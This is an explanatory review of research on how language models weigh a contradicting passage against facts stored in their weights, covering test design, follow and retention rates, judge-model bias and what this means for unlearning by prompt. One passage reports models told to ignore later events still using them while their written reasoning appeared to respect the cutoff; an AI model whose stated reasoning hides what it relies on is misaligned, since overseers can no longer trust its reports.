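# Why a language model given a contradicting passage may still state the original fact, and what this means for unlearning by prompt

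## Remembered facts, supplied passages and unlearning by prompt

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can draw on two sources to answer a question. The first is its training, during which its developers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts a huge body of text well. The second is the text that comes with the question, such as an article the user has pasted in, a document from a search engine, or an instruction from the company that runs the service. The two sources usually agree, or one covers what the other lacks, but sometimes they contradict each other.

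A model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France will probably answer "Lyon" if the question follows a short passage giving Lyon as the capital. It may still answer "Paris", and the wording of the question can affect which answer it gives. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, ran this test with every country and every wrong capital, almost 63,000 pairs, in prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London". Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated it on 31 openly available models, which gave the remembered capital in 30 percent of cases on average. In some models, rephrasing the question changed that share by tens of percentage points.

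A model's *parametric knowledge*, or memory for short, is what it has stored in its weights. The *context* is the text it receives, which *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) says includes user prompts, the earlier conversation and retrieved documents. "Paris", the answer to the bare question, is the *closed-book answer*. The Lyon text is a *counterfactual passage*, one that contradicts the fact the model learned. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) showed how to make such passages in bulk by taking a passage that contains the answer to a question and replacing every mention of that answer with another name. In the paper's example, a sentence about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 became one about Taiwan, and the model still answered "Germany". Germany is the *original answer* and Taiwan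 the *substitute answer*, as Paris and Lyon are in the French case.

A *context-memory conflict* exists when the context and the model's parametric knowledge support different answers, so the same passage can create a conflict for one model and not for another. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024), the researchers first collected each model's closed-book answers, then kept only the questions on which those answers clashed with the accompanying document. The same 7,785 trivia questions produced 2,555 conflicts for Llama2-7B but only 1,185 for the larger Mixtral-8x7B. Because the documents were real, presumably the models were mostly the ones that had the fact wrong. Xu and colleagues distinguish this kind of conflict from two others: documents that contradict one another, and a memory so unsettled that the model's answer changes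 with the phrasing of the question. In the latter case, the model has no firm answer for a passage to overturn.

Models do not look an answer up and then report it. They write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Write θ for the weights, x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the answer. The probability of the next token, in the usual notation (close to that of *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026)), is

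P_θ(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}),

and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these terms. The weights and the prompt both enter at every step. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, while the prompt is new each time.

Adding the Lyon passage to x raises the probability of "Lyon" and lowers that of "Paris", though usually not to zero. Suppose "Lyon" ends up at 95 percent and "Paris" at 5 percent. Software that always picks the most likely token will print "Lyon" every time. But many chatbots pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so they will sometimes print "Paris". Someone who asks such a chatbot twenty times has a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, of seeing "Paris" at least once.

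### Faithful to the passage, or true

In this field, "faithful" can mean either consistent with the supplied text or true of the world. In the French example, "Lyon" is false but faithful to the context, since it follows from the passage, whereas the true answer, "Paris", is unfaithful to the context. *Context faithfulness* means answering from the supplied text when asked to, and saying so when the text does not contain the answer. A fully context-faithful model can still repeat every falsehood it is given. Xu and colleagues therefore list faithfulness to context, faithfulness to memory and factual accuracy as separate aims, with separate methods for each.

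Whether a model should follow the passage or its memory depends on why the two conflict. Xu and colleagues name two main causes. The first is that facts have changed since training. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model that learned that Argentina's men are football world champions, which was true from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. The model should follow a passage reporting that final. The second cause is misinformation, including prompt injection, where an attacker plants text in something the model will read. In that case the model should rely on its memory. A model can't tell which case it is in from the sentence "The capital of France is Lyon" alone. The sentence could come from a reading exercise, an alternative history, a typing error or an attack, and Yu and colleagues say that their own capital-city prompt is ambiguous in this way.

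The effect of a conflict between passage and memory also depends on the task. *Task Matters* (2025) sorts tasks by the knowledge they need: none beyond picking words out of the text, knowledge from the context, knowledge from memory, or both. Applied to the Lyon passage, copying out the last word would need no knowledge, while "Which city is the capital, according to the passage?" would need the context. "Is this passage correct?" would need memory. "How far is the capital in this passage from Marseille?" would need both, because the passage supplies the city and memory has to supply the distance. In the paper's experiments, conflict did little harm on tasks that needed little or no knowledge, but a good deal of harm on knowledge-intensive tasks, even when the instructions spelled out what the model should do.

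So a model that always follows the passage is not necessarily better, and the field has no settled rule for when a model should follow it. In the keynote lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) described the question of when context should overwrite memory as underexplored. Unlearning by prompt avoids much of this ambiguity, because whoever writes the prompt has already decided that the passage should take precedence over the model's memory.

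### What people mean by unlearning

*Machine unlearning* is the attempt to make a trained model lose something it learned. The original motive was privacy. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, lets people demand that companies delete their personal data, and *Machine Unlearning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) points to comparable laws in Canada and California. Researchers often read Article 17 as covering models trained on the data as well as the data itself. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that this reading is still disputed, and that requiring a company to scrap a whole model at one person's request would be an extreme interpretation. Unlearning seemed to offer a way to remove one person's influence from a model and keep the rest.

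Other motives for unlearning came later. Copyright holders object when a model reproduces their books or draws Spider-Man. Safety researchers want models to be unable to help with weapons, and often test this with a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cybersecurity hazards.

Forecasting researchers have a different reason to want unlearning by prompt. Someone who fits a conventional statistical model to a company's share prices from 1960 to 2010 can test it fairly on the years 2010 to 2015. A language model's training data may include information about those later prices, so a good score could reflect recall rather than foresight. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) examines whether a prompt can make a model behave as though its knowledge stopped at an earlier date. This use involves no one's rights and no attacker, and the ignorance has to last only as long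 as the test, but it has to be convincing. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares models told to ignore later events with models that were not trained on them. It finds that the models told to ignore the events kept a systematic advantage, even when their written reasoning appeared to respect the cutoff date.

"Unlearning" is used for three different results. Let D be the training data, D_f the part to forget (the *forget set*) and D_r the rest (the *retain set*).

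*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) defines *exact unlearning* as producing a model whose outputs are statistically indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on D_r. The obvious method is to retrain from scratch without D_f, but this is too expensive for most large models. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, describe a cheaper method, in which developers split the data into portions and save intermediate copies of the model, so that they can restart training from a copy that was not trained on D_f. Developers have to plan for this before training begins.

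*Approximate unlearning* requires only that the altered model come within some bounded distance of the retrained one. Bogen and colleagues caution that the methods backed by proofs come almost entirely from work on smaller models that sort inputs into fixed categories, and do not carry over easily to models that write text.

*When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines *behavioural unlearning* as making the model behave differently from the original on the target knowledge and the same as before on everything else. This definition covers only the model's outputs, so the weights may still contain the target knowledge.

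Researchers disagree about whether behavioural unlearning is really unlearning. Wang, Zhu and their co-authors treat it as a form of approximate unlearning. Bogen and colleagues call it output suppression and think that it arguably has nothing to do with unlearning. The French example supports their view. The definitions of exact and approximate unlearning compare the model with one that never saw the data, whereas the behavioural definition compares the model's new answers with its old ones. A model that now answers "Lyon" passes the behavioural test because its answer is no longer "Paris". But a model that had never learned the capital of France would have no reason to say Lyon. It might admit that it did not know, or guess Paris, as the best-known French city.

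That last possibility shows that exact unlearning has a gap too. Deleting documents from a training set does not remove a fact that thousands of other documents imply. If developers deleted every sentence that calls Paris the capital, a model could still work it out from news reports about the ministries and embassies there. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about phone numbers. A model that has learned what phone numbers look like may generate a particular number even after its developers have removed every record containing it. Exact unlearning therefore may not stop a model from giving the unwanted answer, and behavioural unlearning may stop it while the weights still encode that answer.

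### Why unlearning by prompt depends on context faithfulness

*Prompt-based unlearning* adds an instruction, some examples or a doctored passage to the input x. Unlike weight-based unlearning, it leaves the weights θ unchanged, so it can change only the model's behaviour. It is practical because it needs no retraining, it works on models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface, and the operator can reverse it by deleting a few lines.

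Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, write the model's response as a draw from P_θ(· | u, q), where q is the question and u is the information to forget. Their own method also adjusts the weights beforehand, but the same expression describes any unlearning by prompt if u stands for whatever text the operator adds. If the fact to forget is that Paris is the capital of France, removing u leaves P_θ(Paris | q) exactly as high as it was before the attempt to unlearn, because the fact is still in the weights. The operator can only choose u, which must make P_θ(Paris | u, q) small for every question on which the fact bears, including those that never mention capitals. With the same u, the model should still say that Berlin is the capital of Germany and that the Louvre is in Paris.

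Unlearning by prompt works only to the extent that the prompt overrides the model's memory. If an operator supplies the Lyon passage to hide the original fact and the model still answers "Paris", the unlearning has failed, so the rate at which the model keeps its original answer is the operator's failure rate. Anything that strengthens memory relative to context, whether the size of the model or the fame of the fact, should make unlearning by prompt less effective.

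To make a model unlearn a fact by prompt, an operator might supply the Lyon passage or might write "Answer as if you did not know the capital of France." The passage gives the model a rival answer to copy, whereas the instruction requires it to avoid its likeliest answer without offering a replacement. Results obtained with passages are therefore only indirect evidence about instructions. Instructions can also fail. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had models play survey respondents who knew nothing about the items they were rating, and paired real items with invented twins described in matching terms. A truly ignorant respondent should rate the two alike, but the models still rated favourable real items differently from their twins, even when prompts spelled out the respondent's ignorance. Lee and colleagues call this knowledge *leakage*, and note that their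 estimates depend on the quality of the twins.

Context faithfulness can also work against unlearning. Bogen and colleagues cite "ununlearning", in which a model that has lost some knowledge behaves as if it had it again once someone puts that knowledge in the prompt. A model retrained without the fact about Paris will still answer "Paris" when given an encyclopedia entry on France. An operator who relies on a prompt faces the same difficulty from any user who can add text. Wang, Zhu and their co-authors address this by assuming that users cannot get around the retrieval system or query the underlying model directly. But users can still type what they like into the question, so the operator needs a model that follows the operator's passage over both its own memory and a contrary passage from the user.

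## Measuring whether a model answers from the passage or from memory

An operator who tries to hide a fact behind a passage needs to know how often the fact still comes out. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the question with no passage, and keep it only if the closed-book answer is correct.
2. Write a counterfactual passage for it.
3. Put the passage in the prompt and ask again.
4. Sort the replies into substitute answers, original answers and neither.

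The *follow rate* is the share of the questions on which the model gives the substitute answer, and the *retention rate* is the share on which it gives the original. Testers make choices at every step of the procedure, and some of them affect these rates more than the choice of model does.

### Swapping names in passages

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues introduced the name-swapping method that later studies followed. They took questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number, and replaced that answer in the passage with a random one of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset. They tested T5, an early Google language model, further trained on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches paired with passages that answer them. Given the altered passages, T5 rarely produced the substitute answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20 percent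 of cases, and a version trained on questions about news articles did so in up to 75 percent. Many of the other replies matched neither answer.

To summarise such results in one number, they defined the *memorization ratio*,

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s),

where p_o is the share of original answers and p_s the share of substitute answers. T5's ratio was 29.5 percent on questions from its own training set and 27.1 percent on new questions whose answers had come up in training. On new questions whose answers had not come up, it was 1.5 percent.

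That last figure could mean that T5 read those passages more faithfully, but more likely it remembered few of the answers. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it had no closed-book check. Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that the model answered correctly when given the unaltered passage, which shows that it could find the answers in the text but not that it remembered them.

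Name-swapping also produces some strange text. One altered passage gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile". Human graders found 84 percent of the passages with same-type swaps fluent, compared with 98 percent of the originals. They picked out the intended answer in 82 percent of the swapped passages and 91 percent of the originals. So even a reader who answered only from the passage would have a follow rate well below 100 percent.

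Later researchers used language models to write the whole passage. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave a model a wrong answer to an exam question, without telling it whether the answer was right, and had it write a supporting document. They then had the document rewritten as a social media post, an encyclopedia article and a scientific article. Models generally follow coherent passages like these more often. The models in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* rarely kept their original answer when given real documents, although what they had remembered still affected how well they did. A high retention rate on crudely altered text may therefore reflect the text as much as the model.

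### Checking what the model knows

Suppose a tester collects 200 facts, and the model gets 160 of them right with no passage. The tester then gives it counterfactual passages for those 160, and it produces the substitute answer 128 times, the original 24 times and something else 8 times. The follow rate is 128/160, or 80 percent, and the retention rate is 24/160, or 15 percent. The memorization ratio is 24/(24 + 128), or 15.8 percent.

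Suppose the tester skips the closed-book check and uses all 200 facts. The model has no memorized answer for the other 40 that could compete with the passage, and it gives the substitute answer on 38 of them.

| | With the closed-book check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 160 | 200 |
| Substitute answers | 128 | 166 |
| Original answers | 24 | 24 |
| Neither | 8 | 10 |
| Follow rate | 80% | 83% |
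| Retention rate | 15% | 12% |
| Memorization ratio | 15.8% | 12.6% |

The model has not changed and still restates the same 24 facts, but it now looks more faithful on every measure. The distortion gets worse as the share of unknown facts grows. If a model knew only 40 of the 200 facts and restated 6 of them, its true retention rate would still be 15 percent, but the unfiltered rate would be 3 percent.

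Fouilhé and colleagues found that small models almost never named a book's real author when the prompt gave a false one. But GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights named the right author 0 percent of the time even without the false statement, so this result can't show whether they would follow the prompt over memory. Models above about 1.4 billion weights knew at least 85 percent of world capitals, so a false capital in the prompt usually did contradict what they knew.

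Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2023), in *DisentQA*, reused the name-swapping method on Natural Questions. Their ordinary question-answering model was right 79.3 percent of the time with real passages and 66.8 percent with altered ones, a drop of 12.5 points. Because this average covers both known and unknown facts, it can hide a much larger drop on the known ones. A companion model that saw no passages answered only about 28 percent of the questions correctly. If the whole drop came from questions that the model could answer from memory, it would equal nearly half of those questions. That is an upper estimate, since awkward passages must account for some of the loss.

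A single closed-book question is a rough check of what a model knows. The model may guess right once, or fail to produce something it knows. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) points out that one failure does not show that the knowledge is missing, because a different prompt, or sampling several answers, can bring it out. Missing knowledge in this way does little harm when testing context faithfulness, since the tester only loses a usable question. In unlearning, though, an operator might wrongly conclude that the model has no knowledge to suppress.

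*Task Matters* uses a stricter check, counting a fact as known only if the model gives the same answer to several paraphrases of the question and also rejects the alternatives. It adds the second requirement because models tend to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question suggests. Luo and colleagues kept only the questions that all five of their models answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time, which left 86 of the original 150. Such filters select the facts a model holds most firmly, so the retention rate may be higher than it would be for everything the model knows. Without a filter, though, the tester has to assume that the model knows the facts in the dataset. *When Context Misleads* (2026) found that five models knew between 73.0 and 92.8 percent of the facts in CounterFact, a common source of conflict questions and the easiest of the conflict sets it tried.

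A model can also answer wrongly from a counterfactual passage because it has poor reading comprehension. To separate this from interference by memory, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, added a third kind of passage, about imaginary things. They took 50 facts that ChatGPT had learned in training, such as that Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights. In the contradicting version she fought for immigrants' rights, and in the imaginary version "the Zogloxians" fought for women's rights. All the models scored nearly perfectly on the imaginary passages. On the contradicting ones, GPT-3.5 scored below 70 out of 100, as did GPT-4 with one of two prompts. Since the sentences were equally simple, the difference must come from what the models had learned in training.

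A fall in accuracy on invented material is poor evidence that a model has restated a memory, so the tester has to look at what the wrong answers were. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced every name, date and number in 100 Wikipedia extracts with made-up ones. All nine models tested did worse on reasoning questions about the new versions, but their wrong answers matched the real-world fact only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of the time. This low figure doesn't show that restating is rare in general, because a document about an invented space programme is a much weaker cue for recalling Apollo than one that names Apollo and changes a date.

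### Sorting the replies

Rephrasing the second question can even reverse the result. In Fouilhé and colleagues' capital-city test, Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, never favoured the remembered city when asked questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?", but did so in 95 percent of cases when completing sentences such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is". A tester who tried only the plain question would have concluded that the model always follows the passage.

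One-word replies are easy to sort. Longpre and colleagues counted a reply only if it matched the expected answer exactly, then examined 40 replies to same-type swaps that their software had classified as "other". A fifth of these gave one of the two answers in a different form, such as "the astros" for the Houston Astros. Nearly half were invented answers that did not appear in the passage.

Looser matching, which searches the reply for either name, catches most variants but can't show which answer the model gave when the reply contains both. "The passage says Lyon, but the capital of France is Paris" and "Paris was once the capital, but it is now Lyon" contain the same two names and give opposite answers. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) uses four labels (the remembered answer only, the passage's answer only, both, and neither) and includes all four in the total. A reply with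 both names might count as half a success in a test of context faithfulness, but it is a failure for an operator trying to hide Paris, whichever answer the model gives as correct.

A tester who can see the model's probabilities can also compare those of the two candidate answers, without using a written reply. Fouilhé and colleagues used both methods, and the results for how often a model favoured its memory were almost perfectly correlated (0.98). The correlation was weaker for how often it favoured the passage (0.73), mainly because models sometimes write a third answer, which a comparison of two candidates misses.

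The memorization ratio also ignores third answers and refusals. A more cautious model might respond to the same 160 known facts with 48 substitute answers, 9 originals and 103 refusals. Its ratio would be 9/57, the same 15.8 percent as before. But its retention rate would be under 6 percent instead of 15, which is good for someone hiding facts, and its follow rate would be 30 percent instead of 80, which is bad for someone who wants the model to use the passage. The retention rate is therefore the better measure for unlearning, together with some check that the model still answers what it should.

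Multiple-choice tests avoid the matching problem, but the chosen letter doesn't always show whether the model revealed the original fact. Luo and colleagues had five recent models write a short justification and then a letter. In about a third of the responses, the justification pointed out that the passage conflicted with the model's memory. Models that mentioned the conflict usually chose the answer from memory, but Gemini and the Qwen model sometimes mentioned it and then chose the passage's answer. A score based on the letter counts these responses as following the passage, even though the justification may have revealed the hidden fact. Gemini and the two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) also mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification, so an operator would need to search both.

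### Judges that know the answer

For longer replies, testers usually have a second language model do the scoring. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), for instance, uses a small Llama model to check which facts the tested model has memorized and then sort its replies by meaning, with refusals counted as neither. But the scoring model learned the same facts in training, so it has a context-memory conflict of its own when it must accept "Lyon" as correct because it matches the tester's answer key.

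*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judge models on questions from four datasets, replacing the reference answers with wrong ones and asking the judges whether candidate answers matched them. On the science dataset SciQ, GPT-4o graded 98.5 percent of candidates correctly against the real references but only 49.8 percent against randomly swapped ones, which is about chance. The worst errors came when the candidate agreed with the swapped reference and the judge still marked it wrong. This is the case that matters in a test of context faithfulness. If a judge rejected 20 of the 128 substitute answers in the worked example, the follow rate would drop from 80 to 67.5 percent, and the tested model would look less faithful than it is.

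A further experiment points to memory as the cause. When Lee and colleagues swapped in a wrong answer that the judge believed, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges could follow the grading instructions well enough. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to use the reference cut its loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2, but helped when the swapped answers were plausible. The newer GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every dataset, and a Qwen model trained to reason before answering lost far less than the version without that training. Choosing a good judge therefore removes most of the problem, at least for short factual answers.

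*Task Matters* had the same problem with a judge-based dataset and switched to multiple choice. Another solution is not to ask the judge what is correct. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, the judge sees both candidate answers and only assigns one of the four labels. On samples of 100 replies, its labels were close to those from string matching, which is reassuring, though both methods could make the same mistakes.

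A study of Czech and Slovak facts shows most clearly how much the judge can change a finding. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine open-weight models, with 1.7 to 122 billion weights, turn short lists of structured facts into natural sentences. The lists came in three versions. The factual ones were true, the counterfactual ones replaced names, places and dates with others of the same type, and the fictional ones used invented names. The models wrote in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. A judge model then rated each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the list.

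With Kimi K3 as the judge, the factual texts averaged 4.49, the fictional ones 4.46 and the counterfactual ones 4.44, a penalty of 0.049 points for counterfactual input. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the penalty on the same texts was 0.177, more than three times as large. Kochelka and colleagues had scored 648 of the texts themselves and found that Kimi K3 was the better judge. On texts not used to tune the judge's instructions, Kimi K3's agreement with the human scores was 0.711 and DeepSeek's was 0.350, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Without that check, they note, DeepSeek's figure would have supported a clear finding that models struggle with input that contradicts their memory.

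Even Kimi's smaller figure is uncertain. Kimi K3 scored factual texts 0.35 points higher than the human scorers did, and counterfactual texts 0.16 points higher. This 0.19-point difference is about four times the penalty Kimi measured. Kochelka and colleagues conclude that the effect is small and that they cannot cleanly separate it from the judge's bias. Instructing the models to treat the input as authoritative did not reduce the effect.

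A small effect is to be expected here, because writing up a list is mostly copying, the kind of task that conflict hardly harmed in *Task Matters*. The researchers also chose local facts because models were less likely to know them. When they asked the models to label each list as factual, counterfactual or fictional, the best model was right 54 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent for guessing, and the smallest models did hardly better than guessing. Many of the apparent conflicts were therefore probably with facts the model had never learned, like the 40 unknown facts in the worked example. *Task Matters* used a strict closed-book check and questions that required some understanding of the passage, and got very different results. GPT-5.2, told to rely only on the passage, scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its beliefs than when it agreed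 with them.

### Failures inside a good average

Llama 4 Scout, one of the nine models in the Czech and Slovak study, had an average faithfulness score of 4.77 out of 5. Its input dated the Battle of White Mountain, fought near Prague in 1620, to 2013. The model wrote 1620, although its instructions were to use only the input and preserve every value exactly. When the input gave 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, the model rejected the date because Kryl had not yet been born.

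Errors like these barely change an average score. If every failure lowered a text's score from the maximum of 5 to the minimum of 1, a penalty of 0.049 would correspond to about one failure in 80 texts, or some 400 among the roughly 33,000 counterfactual texts in the comparison. Accuracy percentages can also make a large increase in errors look small. In *MemoReason*, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7 percent on real documents to 92.3 percent on fictitious ones, and its number of errors rose by 78 percent.

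For a company that summarises documents, one altered date in 80 may be tolerable, but someone using a prompt to hide facts usually cares about particular ones, and those may be the ones the model has memorised best. Suppose the operator in the worked example wants to hide 10 facts (the forget set), and all 10 are among the 24 that the model restated. The retention rate is still 15 percent over the full test, but it is 100 percent over the forget set. The operator has to test those 10 facts separately to find this out, using more than one wording of each question.

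## What makes a model keep the original answer

The model in the worked example restated 24 of the 160 facts it knew and gave the substitute answer for most of the others. Whether a model keeps the original answer depends on how the passage is written, how the user words the question, how well the model learned the fact and how absurd the substitute is. It also depends on the model's size and training, and on what the user asked it to do.

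### Coherent passages and patched ones

The two best-known studies of context-memory conflict seem to disagree. In the study by Longpre and colleagues, models given a contradicting passage kept their original answer about 47 percent of the time, whereas in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), they followed the passage about 96 percent of the time. Both figures are as reported in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026).

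The original papers support the contrast but not quite those numbers. Longpre and colleagues gave no overall rate, only separate results for each dataset and model, with the maximums of 20 and 75 percent mentioned earlier. Xie and colleagues showed their single-passage results in a chart. The closest figures they printed come from a test with two counterfactual passages, in which ChatGPT's memorization ratio (original answers as a share of original and substitute answers together) was 3.7 percent. When it gave one of those two answers, it therefore gave the substitute about 96 percent of the time. Ratios for the eight models tested ranged from 1.7 to 15.8 percent. On a second dataset, of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, two versions of the open model Vicuna had ratios of 32 and 45 percent, so models did not always adopt the substitute answer even when the evidence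 for it was fluent.

Xie and colleagues also gave the same models both kinds of passage, so their study is more informative than a comparison across papers. They asked each model questions from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, and had it write out the background to its answer. To make the first kind of passage, they replaced the answer in that background with another name, much as Longpre and colleagues had done. For the second kind, they had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting the substitute. They kept a question only if a separate program confirmed that the written passages supported their answers and the model repeated its answer when shown its own background text. The models then chose between the original answer, the substitute and "uncertain".

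The models, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2, often kept the original answer when a name in the passage had been swapped, but rarely did so when the passage was written from scratch. One swapped passage made London the capital of the United States but still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." A passage written from scratch made Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France and gave it a royal palace, museums and a listing on the government's website. Néma is a town in Mauritania, so this claim is no more believable than the one about London, but every sentence in the passage supports it.

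Coherence therefore explains much of the disagreement, but the new passages also supply reasons to believe the substitute. Fouilhé and colleagues found that such elaboration makes models follow a passage more often even when the shorter version contains no stray clues to the original answer. They replaced a bare statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens making the same claim, and tested 31 models on six kinds of fact, including capitals, authors and company founders. The follow rate rose on every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. The smallest gain was 1 point, for two GPT-2 models, which already followed the bare statement more than 90 percent of the time. The largest was 57 points, for Qwen3-Base-8B, which went from 39 to 97 percent.

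Training also accounts for some of the disagreement. Longpre and colleagues had trained T5 with the document a search system ranked first, which did not always contain the answer. When they trained it on lower-ranked documents, it repeated memorized answers more often, and when they trained it on passages that always contained the answer, it did so less often. A model trained on passages that are often useless may learn to ignore them. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) repeated the name-swapping test on a system trained to read many retrieved passages at once. Its memorization ratio was below 3.6 percent on Natural Questions and below 8.5 percent on a trivia dataset, even though the altered passages were no more coherent than before. Jeripity Venkata attributes this result to the volume of evidence, but the low ratios also depended on giving the system several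 passages during training.

A model is much less likely to follow false passages when one passage in the prompt supports its original answer. When Xie and colleagues replaced one of two counterfactual passages with the model's own background text, ChatGPT's memorization ratio rose from 3.7 to 43 percent and GPT-4's from 8.9 to 65.4 percent. GPT-4 still gave its original answer about half the time when two of three passages contradicted it. The order of the passages mattered only for some models. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33 percent with the supporting passage first and 83 percent with it last, while GPT-4's hardly changed. An operator who uses a false passage to hide a fact therefore has to keep true ones out of the prompt, which is hard to guarantee when a search engine supplies the passages.

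Irrelevant passages can keep a model from giving its remembered answer without contradicting it. When the only passage in the prompt was unrelated to the question, ChatGPT gave its remembered answer just 9.8 percent of the time and mostly chose "uncertain". Llama2-7B gave its remembered answer even less often, but it hardly ever chose "uncertain" and took an answer from the unrelated text 92 percent of the time. Both models had answered these questions consistently before. Part of their apparent acceptance of counterfactual passages may therefore be a tendency to answer from whatever text is in the prompt.

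### The wording of the statement and the question

Yu and colleagues tested capital cities with a single form of question on OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI built for experiments. Fouilhé and colleagues added newer models and four other forms: "The capital of Poland is", "Poland's capital is", "I learned that the capital of Poland is" and "Of course, the capital of Poland is". They kept the false statement before the question the same. The 95-point swing in Qwen3-14B described earlier was the largest, followed closely by the larger Qwen3-32B, which went from 2 to 95 percent. The swing was only 7 to 16 points in GPT-2 models, and in the Pythia models it grew from 23 points in the smallest to 90 in the largest.

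Fouilhé and colleagues leave open which features of language produce these swings. One plausible explanation is that a statement followed by "Q:" and "A:" looks like a reading exercise, whose answer is in the text, whereas "Of course" usually introduces something everybody knows. The models would then be continuing two different kinds of document. The researchers fed every model raw text, without the formatting that marks a user's turn in a chatbot, so the swings may be larger or smaller in ordinary conversations.

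Other changes that should make no difference had large effects. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the follow rate of Pythia-2.8B from 29 to 93 percent. In other model families, the same text often lowered the follow rate, by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 in the smallest Ministral-3 base model. Stating the false capital twice instead of once brought the follow rate of every Pythia model to between 85 and 97 percent.

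Models sometimes repeat the answer in a prompt while taking in little of what the prompt says. When the prompt said that the capital was *not* London, the smallest Pythia model still favoured London over the real capital 97 percent of the time. The largest favoured London 9 percent of the time, down from 51 percent without the negation. A small model that gives the substitute answer may be copying a city it has just seen, and a larger model that gives the original may have understood the sentence better.

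The way a user phrases a false claim also affects whether a model keeps its original answer. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, wrote each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways, including as a command, a rumour, a quotation from an authority, a hesitant suggestion and a line of baby talk. They then asked each model two questions, such as "Is London the capital of France?" and "Is Paris the capital of France?", and counted it as persuaded only if it said yes to London and no to Paris. They tested each model only on facts for which it had answered both questions correctly without the claim. That left 16 usable models out of 18, with 1 to 30 billion weights.

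On average across those models, the most persuasive wordings were baby talk ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London"), commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions and emotional appeals. The least persuasive were counterfactual conditionals, reports of someone else's belief, hedged claims and questions.

Much of this ranking makes sense. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" does not commit the speaker to the claim, so a model can accept the sentence as true and still answer "Paris". "Suppose London is the capital of France" is a request to treat the claim as true. The position of baby talk is harder to explain, because a soothing tone is not evidence about which city is the capital. The ranking also uses each wording's average position across models, so it does not show how many answers a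 change of wording would alter in any one model. It still gives an operator writing a counterfactual passage a reason to assert the substitute outright and leave out words like "might".

### Familiar facts and absurd substitutes

Yu and colleagues found that models kept the real capital more often for countries that came up often in the training data. To test this on models whose training data is secret, Fouilhé and colleagues estimated how often a country came up from how common its name is in ordinary English text. They sorted the countries into ten equal groups by that measure. Pythia-12B kept the real capital in 11 percent of cases for the rarest group and 75 percent for the most common. By the researchers' criteria, 17 of the 31 models showed a clear effect.

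Some of the gap must come from capitals the models never learned, because the test didn't exclude capitals they couldn't name without a passage. But Pythia models of that size knew at least 85 percent of capitals. Even if the unknown ones were all the rarest, they would fill at most the rarest group and half of the next. The share of answers given from memory still rose from about 35 percent in the fourth group to 75 percent in the tenth, so familiarity seems to matter among known facts too.

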